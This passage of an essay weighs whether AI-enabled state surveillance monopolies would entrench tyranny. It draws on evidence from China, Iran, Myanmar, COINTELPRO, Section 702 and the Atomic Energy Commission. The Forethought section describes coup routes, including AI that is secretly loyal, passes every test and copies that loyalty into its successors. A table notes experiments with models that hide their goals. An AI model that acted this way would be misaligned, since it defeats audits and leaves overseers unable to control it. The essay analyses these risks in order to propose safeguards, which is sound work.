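This pattern makes sense because a camera can't identify a protester unless something matches the face to a name. The last row also makes it less likely that prefectures with more police technology were calmer only because they were more modern or better run. But the police did not buy the equipment at random, and the estimate in the first row is imprecise. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main source of China's political stability.

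Rulers also need people to act on the information they collect. *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (Population Studies and Training Center, 2026) presents Han Zhang's argument that dictators depend on local police and neighbourhood workers, but long had little ability to check whether they were patrolling and reporting. Digital records of the officers' movements could make such checks much easier. Surveillance technology may also reduce the number of officers a ruler needs. Beraja and colleagues found that police departments hired fewer people in the year after buying it, with a larger share of the recruits in desk jobs.

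### Syria and Iran

In the Syrian civil war, the government could monitor what people wrote online wherever it left the internet running. Gohdes (2020), in *Repression Technology*, argues that this helped the government select individual targets, particularly in areas it did not fully control. Cutting the connection made it harder for the opposition to organise, but also deprived the government of information and led to more indiscriminate violence. In early figures from Gohdes (2014), about one in four killings in provinces with full internet access was targeted, compared with fewer than one in ten in provinces with none.

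These are shares of all killings, so they do not show that fewer people died where the internet stayed on. The government also chose where to cut the internet. If it did so before assaulting a rebel area, the assault would explain the indiscriminate killing, and the lack of information might have had little to do with it.

Iran has used both surveillance and internet shutdowns. *Repression in the Digital Age*, a post on the blog abuaardvark, reviews Gohdes's book, which covers Iran. In her account, autocrats may shut down the internet when protests threaten to get out of hand. A shutdown hampers the protesters and hides the violence from the outside world, but it leaves the security forces unable to tell who their opponents are.

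Recent events in Iran fit this account fairly well. Years of digital surveillance there prevented neither mass protest nor mass killing. In September 2022 Mahsa Amini died in the custody of the morality police, and protests continued for months. Security forces killed hundreds of people. The following spring, the police announced that they would use cameras to identify women who went without a headscarf, and they sent text-message warnings and impounded cars. So many women still went unveiled that the police could not punish them all. In January 2026, during another wave of national protests, the government cut off almost all internet access. More than 3,000 people died, even by the government's own count.

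### Does surveillance turn democracies into tyrannies?

All of this evidence concerns governments that were already repressive. The careers of Chinese county leaders depend on keeping order, which may explain why they made more arrests once they had better information. An official who needs votes and can lose in court might use the same information differently. The studies therefore show what a tyrant would gain by inheriting a surveillance system, but not whether such a system makes tyranny more likely.

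There is much less evidence on that question. Barez, Friend and colleagues, in *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, list many examples of AI surveillance in democracies, including live facial recognition at protests in Britain, where courts reviewed its use only months later. But they take no position on whether AI is a main cause of the current international trend towards authoritarian politics.

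Surveillance could weaken a democracy without any arrests through a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful activities for fear of being watched. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how much the agency was collecting. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney later found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell abruptly after the disclosures. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found that Google searches also fell for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government. About one in six American writers surveyed that autumn by PEN America, a free-speech organisation, said they had avoided writing or speaking about a subject because of surveillance.

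These studies show that surveillance can change lawful behaviour in a democracy, but reading less about al-Qaeda is very different from giving up political opposition. Millions of Americans joined the Women's March in 2017 and the protests after the murder of George Floyd in 2020, years after Snowden's disclosures. The disclosures also led to some restraint in the United States, where, Xu notes, a 2015 law curtailed the government's surveillance of phone calls. Britain, however, gave bulk collection a new legal basis in 2016, as Barez and colleagues point out.

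The greater danger may come from an elected government already willing to punish its opponents. In 2004 Hugo Chávez's government in Venezuela identified several million voters who had tried to remove him from office, and distributed their names throughout the bureaucracy in a searchable program called Maisanta. Earnings among those listed as opponents then fell by 5 per cent and employment by 1.3 percentage points, according to research that Xu cites. The government needed only a list of names to do this, without cameras or AI. But Chávez was already tightening his control of the courts, so the list is better evidence that information helps an elected leader entrench himself than that it makes him want to.

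Hungary is a more hopeful example. In March 2025 its parliament passed a law allowing police to ban the annual Pride march in Budapest and to use facial recognition to identify attendees and fine them. In June a record crowd marched anyway, probably more than 100,000 people, and the police later announced that they would not fine them. So many people had said they would come that the threat hardly deterred anyone. A small march in a provincial town would have been much easier to stop.

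On this evidence, surveillance is more likely to help a government that has already turned against its opponents than to cause a government to do so. That is still a serious harm, because a democracy is easier to restore while its defenders can organise.

### Why peaceful movements are also at risk

Surveillance threatens peaceful opposition at least as much as it threatens armed rebels. A guerrilla group can divide into secret cells, but strike organisers have to recruit strangers, some of whom may be informers, and tell thousands of people when to stop work. Peaceful campaigns rely on large numbers of people, most of whom are not especially brave or committed, so a modest risk of losing a job or a university place may keep them at home.

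Peaceful movements have the advantage of needing much less secrecy once a crowd has formed. Leipzig and Budapest both suggest that identifying people achieves little when there are too many to punish. The movements are most vulnerable earlier, when a few organisers are trying to find the first few hundred supporters.

In the earlier example, weakening only armed resistance cut a ruler's chance of removal after an abuse from 37 to 31.4 per cent. If surveillance also halved the 30 per cent chance of peaceful removal, the total would fall to about 17 per cent. Most of the drop from 37 per cent would then come from weakening courts, voters and strikers rather than rebels.

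### Would a system limited to catastrophic acts leave protest alone?

Defenders of a monopoly can reply that the state would use surveillance only to detect preparations for mass killing, and that Bostrom's argument does not justify monitoring protest marches.

The reply is convincing for most forms of targeted control, since records of DNA orders can't help police identify strike leaders or stop a petitioner from boarding a train.

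It is much weaker for ubiquitous surveillance, because the equipment does not determine whom the police look for. China's identity scanners raise an alarm for anyone on the blacklist, so the police could switch from finding murderers to finding petitioners by changing the names on it. Legally defining the system's purpose may not help much if officials can stretch the definition. The Stasi's official mission, as Lichter and colleagues note, was to "battle against agents, saboteurs, and diversionists", but it spent much of its time on ordinary citizens. Independent courts in a democracy would probably enforce such limits better, but the limits matter most if those courts lose their independence.

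Even if officials kept strictly to the rules, some people might be afraid to protest, because they respond to what they believe the system does. But the post-Snowden studies give the defenders some support. Penney's study concerned articles related to terrorism, which the surveillance was meant to cover, so its results are compatible with fear limited to that subject. A system that looked only for biological weapons might then discourage people from reading about pathogens but have little effect on union meetings.

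But people would have to believe the limits were real, and few citizens can inspect a security agency's software. Even a little doubt could have large effects. In the example of the two towns, one person's slightly greater caution reduced the protest from ten people to one.

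## Would AI widen the state's advantage even without a monopoly?

Every government so far has needed people to carry out its orders, and people can refuse. If AI lets rulers do without soldiers, rebels can no longer hope for a split in the army. This would be true with or without a monopoly, so it is part of the default risk of tyranny.

### When soldiers and police held back

On 18 May 1989, while protesters occupied Tiananmen Square, Major General Xu Qinxian's superiors ordered him to have 15,000 soldiers and at least 200 armoured vehicles in Beijing by 20 May to enforce martial law. Xu commanded the 38th Group Army, one of China's best units. According to Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), a transcript of his court martial, he answered that the protests were a mass political movement and needed a political solution. He said that battle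 lines are clear in a war, but in Beijing there was no way to separate good people from bad. He told his superiors that they had appointed him and could dismiss him.

He telephoned the order to his army's political commissar, said that he could not command the operation himself, and left his colleagues to decide who would. He did not try to stop anyone else, and the deployment went ahead. On 3 and 4 June, soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed people, or thousands by some estimates, according to The New York Times' *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square*. The Independent Chinese PEN Center reports that the general lost his command and went to prison for five years.

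His refusal failed because the leadership could use other commanders. His notes from the briefing recorded a plan to send 50,000 troops. China had about three million soldiers, so fewer than one in fifty had to obey. The prosecutors still took his example seriously, and read out leaflets from the square that called him a hero of democracy.

The 8,000 police and soldiers on duty at the Leipzig march that October did not have to disobey a direct order. They received no order from Berlin to intervene and eventually withdrew, according to *9 October in Leipzig*. The city's police chief had proposed the retreat because the crowd was so large. Activists had distributed 30,000 leaflets asking both the marchers and the security forces to avoid violence, according to Museum in der Runden Ecke's *October 9, 1989*. The regime was also losing support among the people it relied on. Party members who might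 have had to confront the protesters were resigning in large numbers because they did not want to act against their own people, according to the Stasi-Mediathek, an online archive of secret police records.

A ruler can't replace thousands of soldiers who may refuse to fire as easily as he can replace one general. If he doubts that they will obey, he may not give the order. This check is unreliable, since soldiers did fire on protesters in Beijing in 1989, but it has sometimes decided whether a regime survived.

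### What changes when machines obey

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes two ways human security forces restrain a government. The government can't be too harsh to them or the part of the population they come from, because they could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. They can also refuse particular orders. Automation weakens both restraints, because machines have no relatives among protesters and don't need to be paid or persuaded.

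Most governments also depend on taxes from their citizens' work, which gives rulers a reason to keep those citizens educated and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by AI profits to today's oil states, which can ignore much of their population because they hardly tax it. If the economy could run without human workers, citizens could no longer put pressure on a ruler by striking.

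*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, examines how one person or a small group could use AI to seize a country. It identifies three sources of danger: AI systems could be openly loyal to one leader, they could be secretly loyal to someone, or a small group could have sole access to abilities far beyond everyone else's, for instance in hacking or weapons design. The table lists the main routes to power and some of Forethought's proposed safeguards.

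| Route to power | How it would work | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed chain of command | Military robots obey the head of state even when his orders are illegal | Divide control so that no one person commands enough machines for a coup |
| Secret loyalty | A developer's AI passes every test but serves him, and builds the same loyalty into its successors | Independent audits of models and their training data, and several suppliers |
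| Hacking | A group with much better cyber tools takes over or disables the army's machines | Use the best cyber tools to secure those machines first |
| Secret arms build-up | AI designs weapons and robots make them, with no workers who might talk | Government oversight of weapons development |
| Gradual takeover from within | An elected leader uses AI for propaganda and surveillance, and replaces officials with loyal systems | Ban partisan uses of government AI, and give the legislature access to strong AI too |

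A plotter would not need to control the whole army. Forethought notes that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. The hardest part of designing safeguards is deciding what a military AI should do in a constitutional crisis, when the president and parliament each claim the law supports them. Armies may also be reluctant to buy machines that sometimes disobey.

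If designers solved these problems, machines could be a better check on a ruler than soldiers are. General Xu's superiors found other officers to take his place, but if every copy of a military AI refused to fire on peaceful crowds, a ruler could not find a more willing copy. The same uniformity makes failure worse, because one hidden flaw could make every machine obey him.

### A tax office with no one to object

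AI could remove the restraint that a government's employees provide, even without robots. In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, Barak (2026), a computer scientist who works at OpenAI but was giving his own opinions, describes an American tax agency staffed by AI. He argues that the models available in March 2026 could already do much of this work, or nearly could. The agency's leaders could order investigations of their political enemies on a huge scale, and no employee would leak the plan or refuse to take part.

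Training each AI agent to behave ethically might not prevent political targeting. An agent that audits one person sees only that person's file and may have no way of knowing that somebody chose that person for political reasons. A human auditor reads the news and may notice that all of this month's cases involve government critics.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has a million taxpayers, 10,000 of whom are prominent critics of the government. The tax agency can audit 10,000 people a year, and 30 per cent of audits, whether of critics or anyone else, find a punishable mistake. If the agency picks people at random, it will audit about 100 critics and fine 30. If it audits only critics, it will fine 3,000. Each audit could be accurate and each fine lawful, and the abuse would show only in whom the agency chose to audit.

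Someone therefore has to examine the whole pattern. Forethought recommends that AI projects log how people use their systems and review the logs over many sessions, because some misuse can't be seen in any single session. Barak thinks AI can expand oversight as well as surveillance. But the reviewers would have to be independent of the agency's leaders, and secrecy makes independence harder. Barak points out that the public might never have learned of the National Security Agency's overreach without Edward Snowden, and a workforce of AI agents would have no such whistleblower.

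### Would an invulnerable ruler kill more people?

In a footnote to "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Bostrom considers the extreme case of leaders who would kill a very large share of their own people to keep power or gain resources. Today this would usually backfire by provoking revolts and wrecking the economy. If a centralised AI police force could suppress any resistance and robots could replace the lost workers, neither consequence would deter such leaders.

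Bostrom sees some hope, because the same technology would weaken a ruler's motive to kill. A ruler whose police could suppress any revolt would not need to kill people to stay in power. Automation would also make his country so rich that he could support everyone with a small part of its income. If output grew tenfold, for example, a tenth of it would be enough to give the whole population its present income.

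This removes two practical motives for mass murder but leaves hatred and ideology, which have also led rulers to commit it. Even a generous ruler of this kind would be a tyrant, and his subjects would live well only as long as he chose. Bostrom's point is therefore a better reason to expect less killing than less tyranny.

### What already exists

Most of this is a forecast. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that its scenarios need AI far more capable than anything then available, though it thought such AI could plausibly arrive within five or ten years. The parts that exist so far mostly help human officials and soldiers do their jobs.

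| Development | Status |
|---|---|
| Facial recognition that helps police to identify protesters | In use |
| Drones that steer themselves for the last part of an attack | In use in Ukraine |
| AI that helps soldiers choose targets | Reportedly in use in the war with Iran, according to Barak |
| AI models that hide their real goals | Shown in experiments, but still crude and easy to detect, according to Forethought in 2025 |
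| Tax offices or ministries staffed mainly by AI | Forecast |
| Robot forces that can replace soldiers and police | Forecast |

AI that does office work will probably arrive before a robot army, since it needs no new hardware. Barak doubts that large general-purpose models will fly armed drones, because an autonomous drone must carry its own software to keep working when the enemy jams its connection. At least for such weapons, small, cheap models matter more than the giant ones that only a few companies can build, and this may help rebels too.

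### Cheap drones in Myanmar

Myanmar's civil war shows that a new weapon can help the weaker side first. The groups that took up arms after the 2021 coup had little ammunition and no aircraft when they began using small commercial drones that December. They have since carried out more than 2,100 drone strikes in over 600 places, according to figures from the conflict monitor ACLED in NDTV's *The Growing Drone Wars In Myanmar*. One unit, led by a former long-distance bus driver, built armed drones using instructions from TikTok, Instagram and YouTube. Others 3D-printed parts.

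The army responded with drones and jammers, and also began using a cheap weapon of its own, the paramotor, which is a paraglider with an engine on the pilot's back. Pilots drop mortar shells by hand, and in October 2025 one of them killed at least 24 people at a candlelight vigil, according to The Independent's *Myanmar military using paramotors and gyrocopters for aerial attacks on civilians*. Paramotors are slow and work best against people who cannot shoot back. Using them on those targets frees the army's better aircraft to attack stronger groups near the borders.

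Neither side has won. On 10 September 2026, six drones attacked the Tada-U air base, which shares a runway with Mandalay's international airport. State media claimed that the army had intercepted all six, but the airport was still closed two days later, according to AGC Communication News' *MYANMAR. La Giunta perde la superiorità aerea*. Rebels have also learned to strike supply helicopters as they land. This threatens the army's isolated garrisons but does not stop its jets, according to *Myanmar’s resistance is hunting junta helicopters at the landing zone* (Midgard OSINT Review, 2026). ACLED still considers air power the army's clearest advantage.

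Myanmar's resistance holds more than a third of the country, according to YAC News' *Five years after the coup, Myanmar's resistance holds more than a third* (2026), though such figures are rough because control of many areas is disputed. The general who led the coup now calls himself president. The situation resembles the pattern Welsh described, in which insurgents make territory ungovernable but can't protect what they build there.

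The rebels also depend on China for many of their drone parts. China has influence over the armed groups on its border, and in April 2025 it pressured one of them into giving the city of Lashio back to the army. People fly most of these drones by remote control, so the war is evidence about cheap hardware more than about AI. Autonomous drones might help rebels, who have few trained pilots, but they would also let a government fight with fewer soldiers and worry less about their loyalty.

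### Can the opposition have the same AI?

A government's AI gives it less of an advantage if its opponents have AI that is nearly as good. Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI put the best of these a few months behind the leading closed models. In July the UK AI Security Institute also put the gap at a few months, but for cyber tasks only.

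A short delay may matter little while progress is steady. If a useful ability doubles every four months and the opposition is four months behind, it has half the state's ability, which is a handicap but not a hopeless one. But if the state then used its AI to speed up its research tenfold while the opposition's pace stayed the same, four months later the state would be ten doublings ahead, with about a thousand times the opposition's ability. Forethought worries about this kind of acceleration, but nobody knows whether it will happen.

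A government would still have an advantage over a resistance group that used the same AI model. With large data centres, the government can run millions of copies of a model that the group runs on a few computers. It also has the cameras, tax records and police that make the model's answers useful.

Opposition movements have so far used AI mostly to communicate. In December 2023 the party of Imran Khan, Pakistan's imprisoned former prime minister, played supporters a speech in an AI copy of his voice. After Venezuela's disputed 2024 election, journalists used AI-generated presenters to read the news, to protect human presenters from arrest. These uses make censorship harder, but they don't protect anyone from soldiers. Khan stayed in prison even after candidates his party backed won more seats than any other group in the February 2024 election.

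AI seems more likely to strengthen governments than their armed opponents, because governments have more computers, more data and more machines for AI to control. Myanmar is a good reason not to be certain of this.

### How much would armed resistance have left to lose?

If AI makes revolts hopeless, a monopoly can't reduce their chance of success much further. In the earlier model, d was the chance that rebels organise undetected and w the chance that they then win. Suppose AI cuts w from 0.2 to 0.02, and the monopoly's surveillance cuts d from 0.5 to 0.1. The last column again uses a loss of 100 units for a ruler who is overthrown.

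| Situation | d | w | Chance of overthrow | Gain above which abuse pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's technology, no monopoly | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 10 |
| Today's technology with the monopoly | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 2 |
| Advanced AI, no monopoly | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Advanced AI with the monopoly | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.2 |

With today's technology, the monopoly lowers the chance of overthrow by 8 percentage points, from 10% to 2%. With advanced AI, the chance is only 1% even without the monopoly, so the same four-fifths reduction lowers it by only 0.8 of a point.

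The loss could be even smaller, because the default may also include a lot of surveillance. Kulveit and colleagues expect that a state with sufficiently advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it early. If that alone cut d to 0.2, the monopoly would lower the chance of overthrow from 0.004 to 0.002, a fifth of a percentage point.

Anyone who opposes the monopoly because it would end armed resistance therefore has to explain why armed resistance would survive without it. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument depends on the value of w, on what causes w to fall and on whether armed resistance is the only thing at stake.

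### If the forecast is wrong

Nobody knows whether AI will cut rebels' chances to a tenth of what they are now. If it is equally likely to do that or to change nothing, the expected loss to resistance from the monopoly is 4.4 points, halfway between 0.8 and 8 and still more than half the original loss. Even someone who is 90 per cent sure of the forecast should expect a loss of about 1.5 points, nearly twice the 0.8 in the table.

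The error could also go the other way. If cheap autonomous weapons raised w to 0.3, the monopoly's surveillance would lower the chance of overthrow by 12 percentage points, from 0.15 to 0.03. People who are unsure about the effects of AI should therefore give less weight to the loss of armed resistance, but not ignore it.

Waiting for better evidence would help only if the dangerous technology arrived slowly. Bostrom thinks that in some scenarios the surveillance would have to be in place before anyone invents the technology. In those cases, a government would have to decide whether to set up the surveillance before it knew how AI had changed the balance of force.

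### If the monopoly causes the widening

The arithmetic is based on the assumption that AI would strengthen the state no matter which technology the monopoly covered. That is reasonable for a monopoly on pathogens or DNA synthesis, which has almost no effect on who controls military robots, but not for a monopoly on advanced AI.

Forethought lists government centralisation among the things that could put the most powerful AI in a few hands, and notes that officials might choose it to keep AI from terrorists and rival states. The case for the state monopoly rests on the same reasoning. If AI would otherwise have stayed widely available and left w at 0.2, then a monopoly that both restricted AI and watched everyone would be responsible for the whole fall from 0.10 to 0.002, and its defenders could not argue that resistance would have been hopeless anyway.

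*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends nearly the opposite policy, which is to spread data centres across democratic countries and let many parties use the best AI. But wide access would also help anyone who wanted to build a biological weapon. Forethought suggests a compromise in which developers share general reasoning and strategic abilities as widely as is safe. Where public release is too dangerous, they would still give access to auditors, oversight bodies and both the executive and the legislature. Forethought also advises governments to avoid a single central project unless they need one to reduce other risks.

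This kind of compromise would do little for rebels, because an oversight committee would not give them access. It would help a parliament or a court resist a president, which may matter more. The narrower the state's exclusive access, the stronger the claim that the monopoly itself does little to weaken resistance.

### If other checks matter more

A stronger state also makes it more important to prevent tyranny, because people may be unable to end it later. For example, a tyranny with a 5 per cent chance of falling each year would last 20 years on average. If AI reduced that chance to 0.5 per cent, the average would rise to 200 years, and preventing the tyranny would spare people ten times as many years of it. Forethought warns that leaders who took power with AI might keep it indefinitely.

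In the earlier example, peaceful checks such as courts, voters and strikers had a 30 per cent chance of removing a ruler after an abuse. With advanced AI and no monopoly, his total risk of removal is about 31 per cent, nearly all of it from these checks. The monopoly's surveillance would lower that risk by about half a percentage point if it weakened only armed rebels, but to about 15 per cent if it also halved the peaceful checks' chance of success. The claim that there is little left to lose is therefore true only of armed resistance, and a monopoly that exposed strikers and opposition parties could still do great harm.

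Some peaceful checks will also weaken if machines replace workers and officials. Tax inspectors, for example, can't put pressure on a government by striking once software does their work. Courts and legislatures would then have to control the machines directly, by deciding who may give them orders, which orders they must refuse and who may inspect them. They would have to do this early because engineers must settle what a machine will refuse before anyone deploys it, whereas Leipzig's police chief could decide with the crowd in front of him.

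## How have surveillance and regulatory powers been abused?

Officials have often abused powers much weaker than those a state monopoly would give them. The abuser may be a single official with private motives, a government pursuing its opponents, an agency protecting its own interests or an outsider who breaks into the state's systems.

### Individual officials

The US National Security Agency (NSA) may intercept foreigners' communications to gather intelligence. Between 1998 and 2003, an NSA employee working abroad used this power to listen to the calls of nine foreign women, with no intelligence purpose. He came under investigation after a woman he was sleeping with told a colleague she suspected he was listening to her calls. The agency suspended him without pay, and he resigned before it decided on a punishment.

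The public learned of this in September 2013, when the agency's inspector general told Senator Charles Grassley about 12 confirmed cases of deliberate misuse since 2003. Many involved partners or former partners. One man searched for six email addresses belonging to his ex-girlfriend on his first day with access. An audit caught him within days, but several other cases emerged only because the offenders confessed.

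Such spying frightens its victims, but it does little to make tyranny more likely, because the offenders want to keep it secret from their superiors.

### COINTELPRO

From 1956 to 1971 the FBI ran a set of secret programmes called COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program". The bureau had authority to investigate foreign subversion and political violence, but no law allowed it to sabotage lawful political groups. The bureau first targeted the Communist Party and later the Ku Klux Klan, Black organisations and the student left. Agents sent anonymous letters to break up marriages, tried to get people sacked and provoked quarrels between groups.

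The FBI's surveillance of Martin Luther King Jr. began with an authorised wiretap and escalated into harassment. Attorney General Robert Kennedy approved the wiretap in October 1963, after the FBI claimed that one of King's advisers was a secret Communist. The bureau then hid microphones in King's hotel rooms. In November 1964 it posted him a tape of the recordings with an anonymous letter, which he took as an invitation to kill himself. Presidents also used the bureau against their critics. Lyndon Johnson had it check its files on the staff of Barry Goldwater, his opponent in the 1964 election.

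COINTELPRO came to light because burglars broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, in March 1971 and sent its files to newspapers. One page bore the word "COINTELPRO", and Carl Stern, a television reporter, sued the government and obtained documents that explained it. The FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, had closed the programmes within weeks of the burglary.

In 1975 and 1976 a Senate committee under Frank Church investigated the intelligence agencies and found that FBI headquarters held more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files. Congress then set up permanent intelligence committees and, in 1978, passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which required a special court to approve national security wiretaps inside the country. In a separate case, a jury convicted two senior FBI officials of approving illegal break-ins during a hunt for left-wing bombers, but President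 Reagan pardoned them.

The programmes lasted 15 years in a democracy with independent courts and a free press. They did not turn the country into a tyranny, and the civil rights movement won its main legal victories while the FBI was working against it.

### The FBI's searches under Section 702

In 2008 Congress added Section 702 to the same act. The section lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual court orders, as NEPM's *Why Congress is fighting over a central tool of American surveillance* (2026) explains. The agencies also collect messages from Americans who write to those foreigners. FBI staff may search the collection for an American's name without a warrant if the search is reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime.

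FBI staff broke this rule on a large scale. A surveillance court opinion that the government released in May 2023 described more than 278,000 improper searches over several years. LEX 18's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* reports that some concerned the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, the racial justice protests of 2020 and political figures. Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* quotes a letter from civil liberties groups, which says that FBI staff also searched for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Unlike COINTELPRO, these violations came to light through routine oversight by government reviewers.

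In 2021 the FBI changed its software so that searches excluded this data unless the user asked for it, and it began requiring a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. Its own audits found that the share of searches that followed the rules rose from 82 to 96 per cent. The government's annual figures also show a steep fall in the number of searches for Americans' information.

| Twelve months to November | FBI searches for Americans' information |
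|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |

The fall is real but probably smaller than it looks. Roughly half of the 2021 total came from a single investigation into hacking. The later figures may also be too low, because an official count can easily miss searches that leave no record. In March 2026 the surveillance court objected to search filters that let analysts pull out Americans' messages without the required approvals, justifications or records, according to a WIRED report excerpted in Drudge Retort's *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans*. The court still approved another year of surveillance, and by October the government had missed its own deadline and still not published the ruling.

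The Section 702 surveillance power lapsed on 12 June 2026. Democrats had refused to extend it after President Trump chose Bill Pulte as acting director of national intelligence, apparently because they believed Pulte had abused his power as head of the federal housing finance agency. LEX 18 reports that he had used that post to help start dubious mortgage fraud investigations of people Trump saw as adversaries.

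The lapse of Section 702 has changed little so far. Congress wrote the law so that surveillance could continue until the court's latest annual approval expired, an American Civil Liberties Union lawyer says in Shutt's *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves*. That approval expires on 17 March 2027. The law's supporters want it renewed before then because about 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing draws on it, according to members of Congress cited in CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring due to inaction*.

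The House voted 235–191 in April to renew Section 702 until 2029, with criminal penalties for knowingly breaking the search rules, but the Senate voted 52–47 against taking up the bill. In late November, Senator Mark Warner thought a renewal could pass that year only as part of a larger bill, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. Reform groups objected that this would prevent a separate vote on requiring warrants.

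### Outsiders who break in

Vodafone's Greek network contained equipment that let the police tap phones lawfully. In 2004, around the time of the Athens Olympics, unknown intruders installed software that secretly switched on this function. It copied the calls of more than 100 people, including Prime Minister Kostas Karamanlis and several ministers, to 14 prepaid mobile phones. Vodafone had not bought the companion program that would have shown its staff which taps were active.

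In January 2005, an update to the intruders' software stopped some customers' text messages from arriving. Ericsson, which had made the equipment, investigated and found the hidden code. Vodafone removed it before the police could trace the people listening. The government didn't tell the public until February 2006. A regulator fined Vodafone €76 million. In 2015 the Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant for an American official who had worked at the embassy in Athens.

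The United States has since suffered a much larger intrusion. A 1994 law requires US telephone companies to build networks that the police can tap with a court order. In autumn 2024 American newspapers and officials revealed that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to China, had broken into several of these companies. By December the White House had counted at least nine. The hackers copied call records in bulk, listened in on some people in government and politics, and took information about court-ordered wiretaps. A foreign intelligence service can use a list of wiretaps to learn which of its spies the FBI suspects.

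In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that the 1994 law obliged the companies to secure their networks. In November, under new leadership, it withdrew the ruling.

Either of these intrusions could happen under an honest government with strict courts. The Greek intruders used a surveillance system that Vodafone already had. The High-tech Panopticon would be far more valuable to intruders, because it would hold live video of every official, soldier and judge in the country.

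### The Atomic Energy Commission

The closest American precedent for a state monopoly on a dangerous technology is the Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the wartime bomb project in January 1947. The government owned all the fissile material, and nearly all information about making or using it was secret. In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to build reactors and made the commission responsible for both promoting nuclear power and policing its safety.

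The secrecy had a good purpose, to keep other countries from building bombs, but it also let the commission hide its own conduct. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the nuclear programme injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to learn how quickly the body gets rid of it, which would help set safety limits for workers. Most of the patients were never told what they had received. In April 1947, a commission official ordered staff to keep secret any document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", neither of which concerns national defence.

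A congressional report described the experiments in 1986 but attracted little attention. In November 1993 Eileen Welsome, a reporter for the *Albuquerque Tribune*, named several of the patients. President Clinton appointed a committee, which found that the government had sponsored nearly 4,000 human radiation experiments between 1944 and 1974, many of them harmless tracer studies. Clinton apologised in 1995, and the following year, when almost all the patients were dead, the government agreed to pay $4.8 million to the families of 12 victims.

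The commission also hid possible dangers. In 1957 it published a study estimating that the worst reactor accident might kill 3,400 people. When its experts repeated the work in the mid-1960s for larger reactors, they estimated up to 45,000 deaths. The commission did not publish the new study until 1973, when it faced a lawsuit. The figure was a worst case with no probability attached, and no American reactor has had such an accident. But Congress and the public could have used the estimate when they were deciding where to build reactors.

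This is a form of *regulatory capture*, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Companies usually do this by lobbying or hiring former officials. The Atomic Energy Commission needed little outside pressure, because a frightening safety report would have made it harder to promote nuclear power, which was its other job. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave the two jobs to separate agencies. Under a full state monopoly, the conflict of interest is harder to remove because the state both runs the dangerous facilities and inspects them.

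The commission's power over security clearances also allowed *selective licensing*, in which officials grant or refuse permission based on whom they like. J. Robert Oppenheimer had led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs and later advised against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. In 1954 the commission voted 4–1 to withhold his clearance. Its chairman, Lewis Strauss, was a personal enemy and received FBI reports on Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers. In December 2022 the Department of Energy annulled the decision because the process had been unfair.

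Oppenheimer had in fact lied to security officers during the war and had many Communist friends. Genuine faults like these make selective licensing hard to prove. If the rules are strict enough, officials can find a fault in almost anybody, and they abuse their power by looking for faults only in some people.

### Butler and Kurtz

After the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters, investigators were under pressure to prevent the next biological attack. In January 2003, Thomas Butler, a plague specialist at Texas Tech University, reported that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing from his laboratory. Dozens of FBI agents came to Lubbock. After long questioning, Butler signed a statement saying he had accidentally destroyed the vials. He later withdrew the statement, claiming that the agents had misled him.

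Prosecutors charged him with 69 offences. The jury acquitted him of lying to the FBI and of most of the charges about handling plague, but convicted him on 47 counts. Three concerned a mislabelled package of plague samples that he had sent to Tanzania, and the other 44 concerned research contract money that the university said he had kept from it. He went to prison for two years. Nobody has shown that he intended any harm with plague.

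The case against Steven Kurtz was weaker. Kurtz taught art at the University at Buffalo and used harmless bacteria in exhibitions about biotechnology. In May 2004 his wife died of heart failure, and the police who answered his emergency call noticed his laboratory equipment. FBI agents detained him, searched his house in protective suits and took his bacteria, computers and manuscripts. A grand jury brought no bioterrorism charges. Prosecutors instead accused him of mail and wire fraud, which carried a maximum penalty of 20 years in prison. They brought the charges because Robert Ferrell, a geneticist, had ordered $256 worth of bacteria for Kurtz through the account of Ferrell's university.

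Ferrell, who was seriously ill, pleaded guilty to a minor offence in 2007 and paid a $500 fine. In April 2008 a judge dismissed the case against Kurtz because the claims in the indictment, even if true, did not amount to a crime.

The authorities were right to investigate both men at first, because missing plague is alarming, and so is a home laboratory in a house with an unexplained death. The problem was that prosecutors, after finding no plot, charged the suspects with something else. If a monopoly's software raised thousands of false alarms a day, investigators would search far more homes and accounts, and most would contain evidence of some minor offence. A rule limiting investigators to catastrophic threats would have to cover what they may do with anything else they find.

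### Function creep

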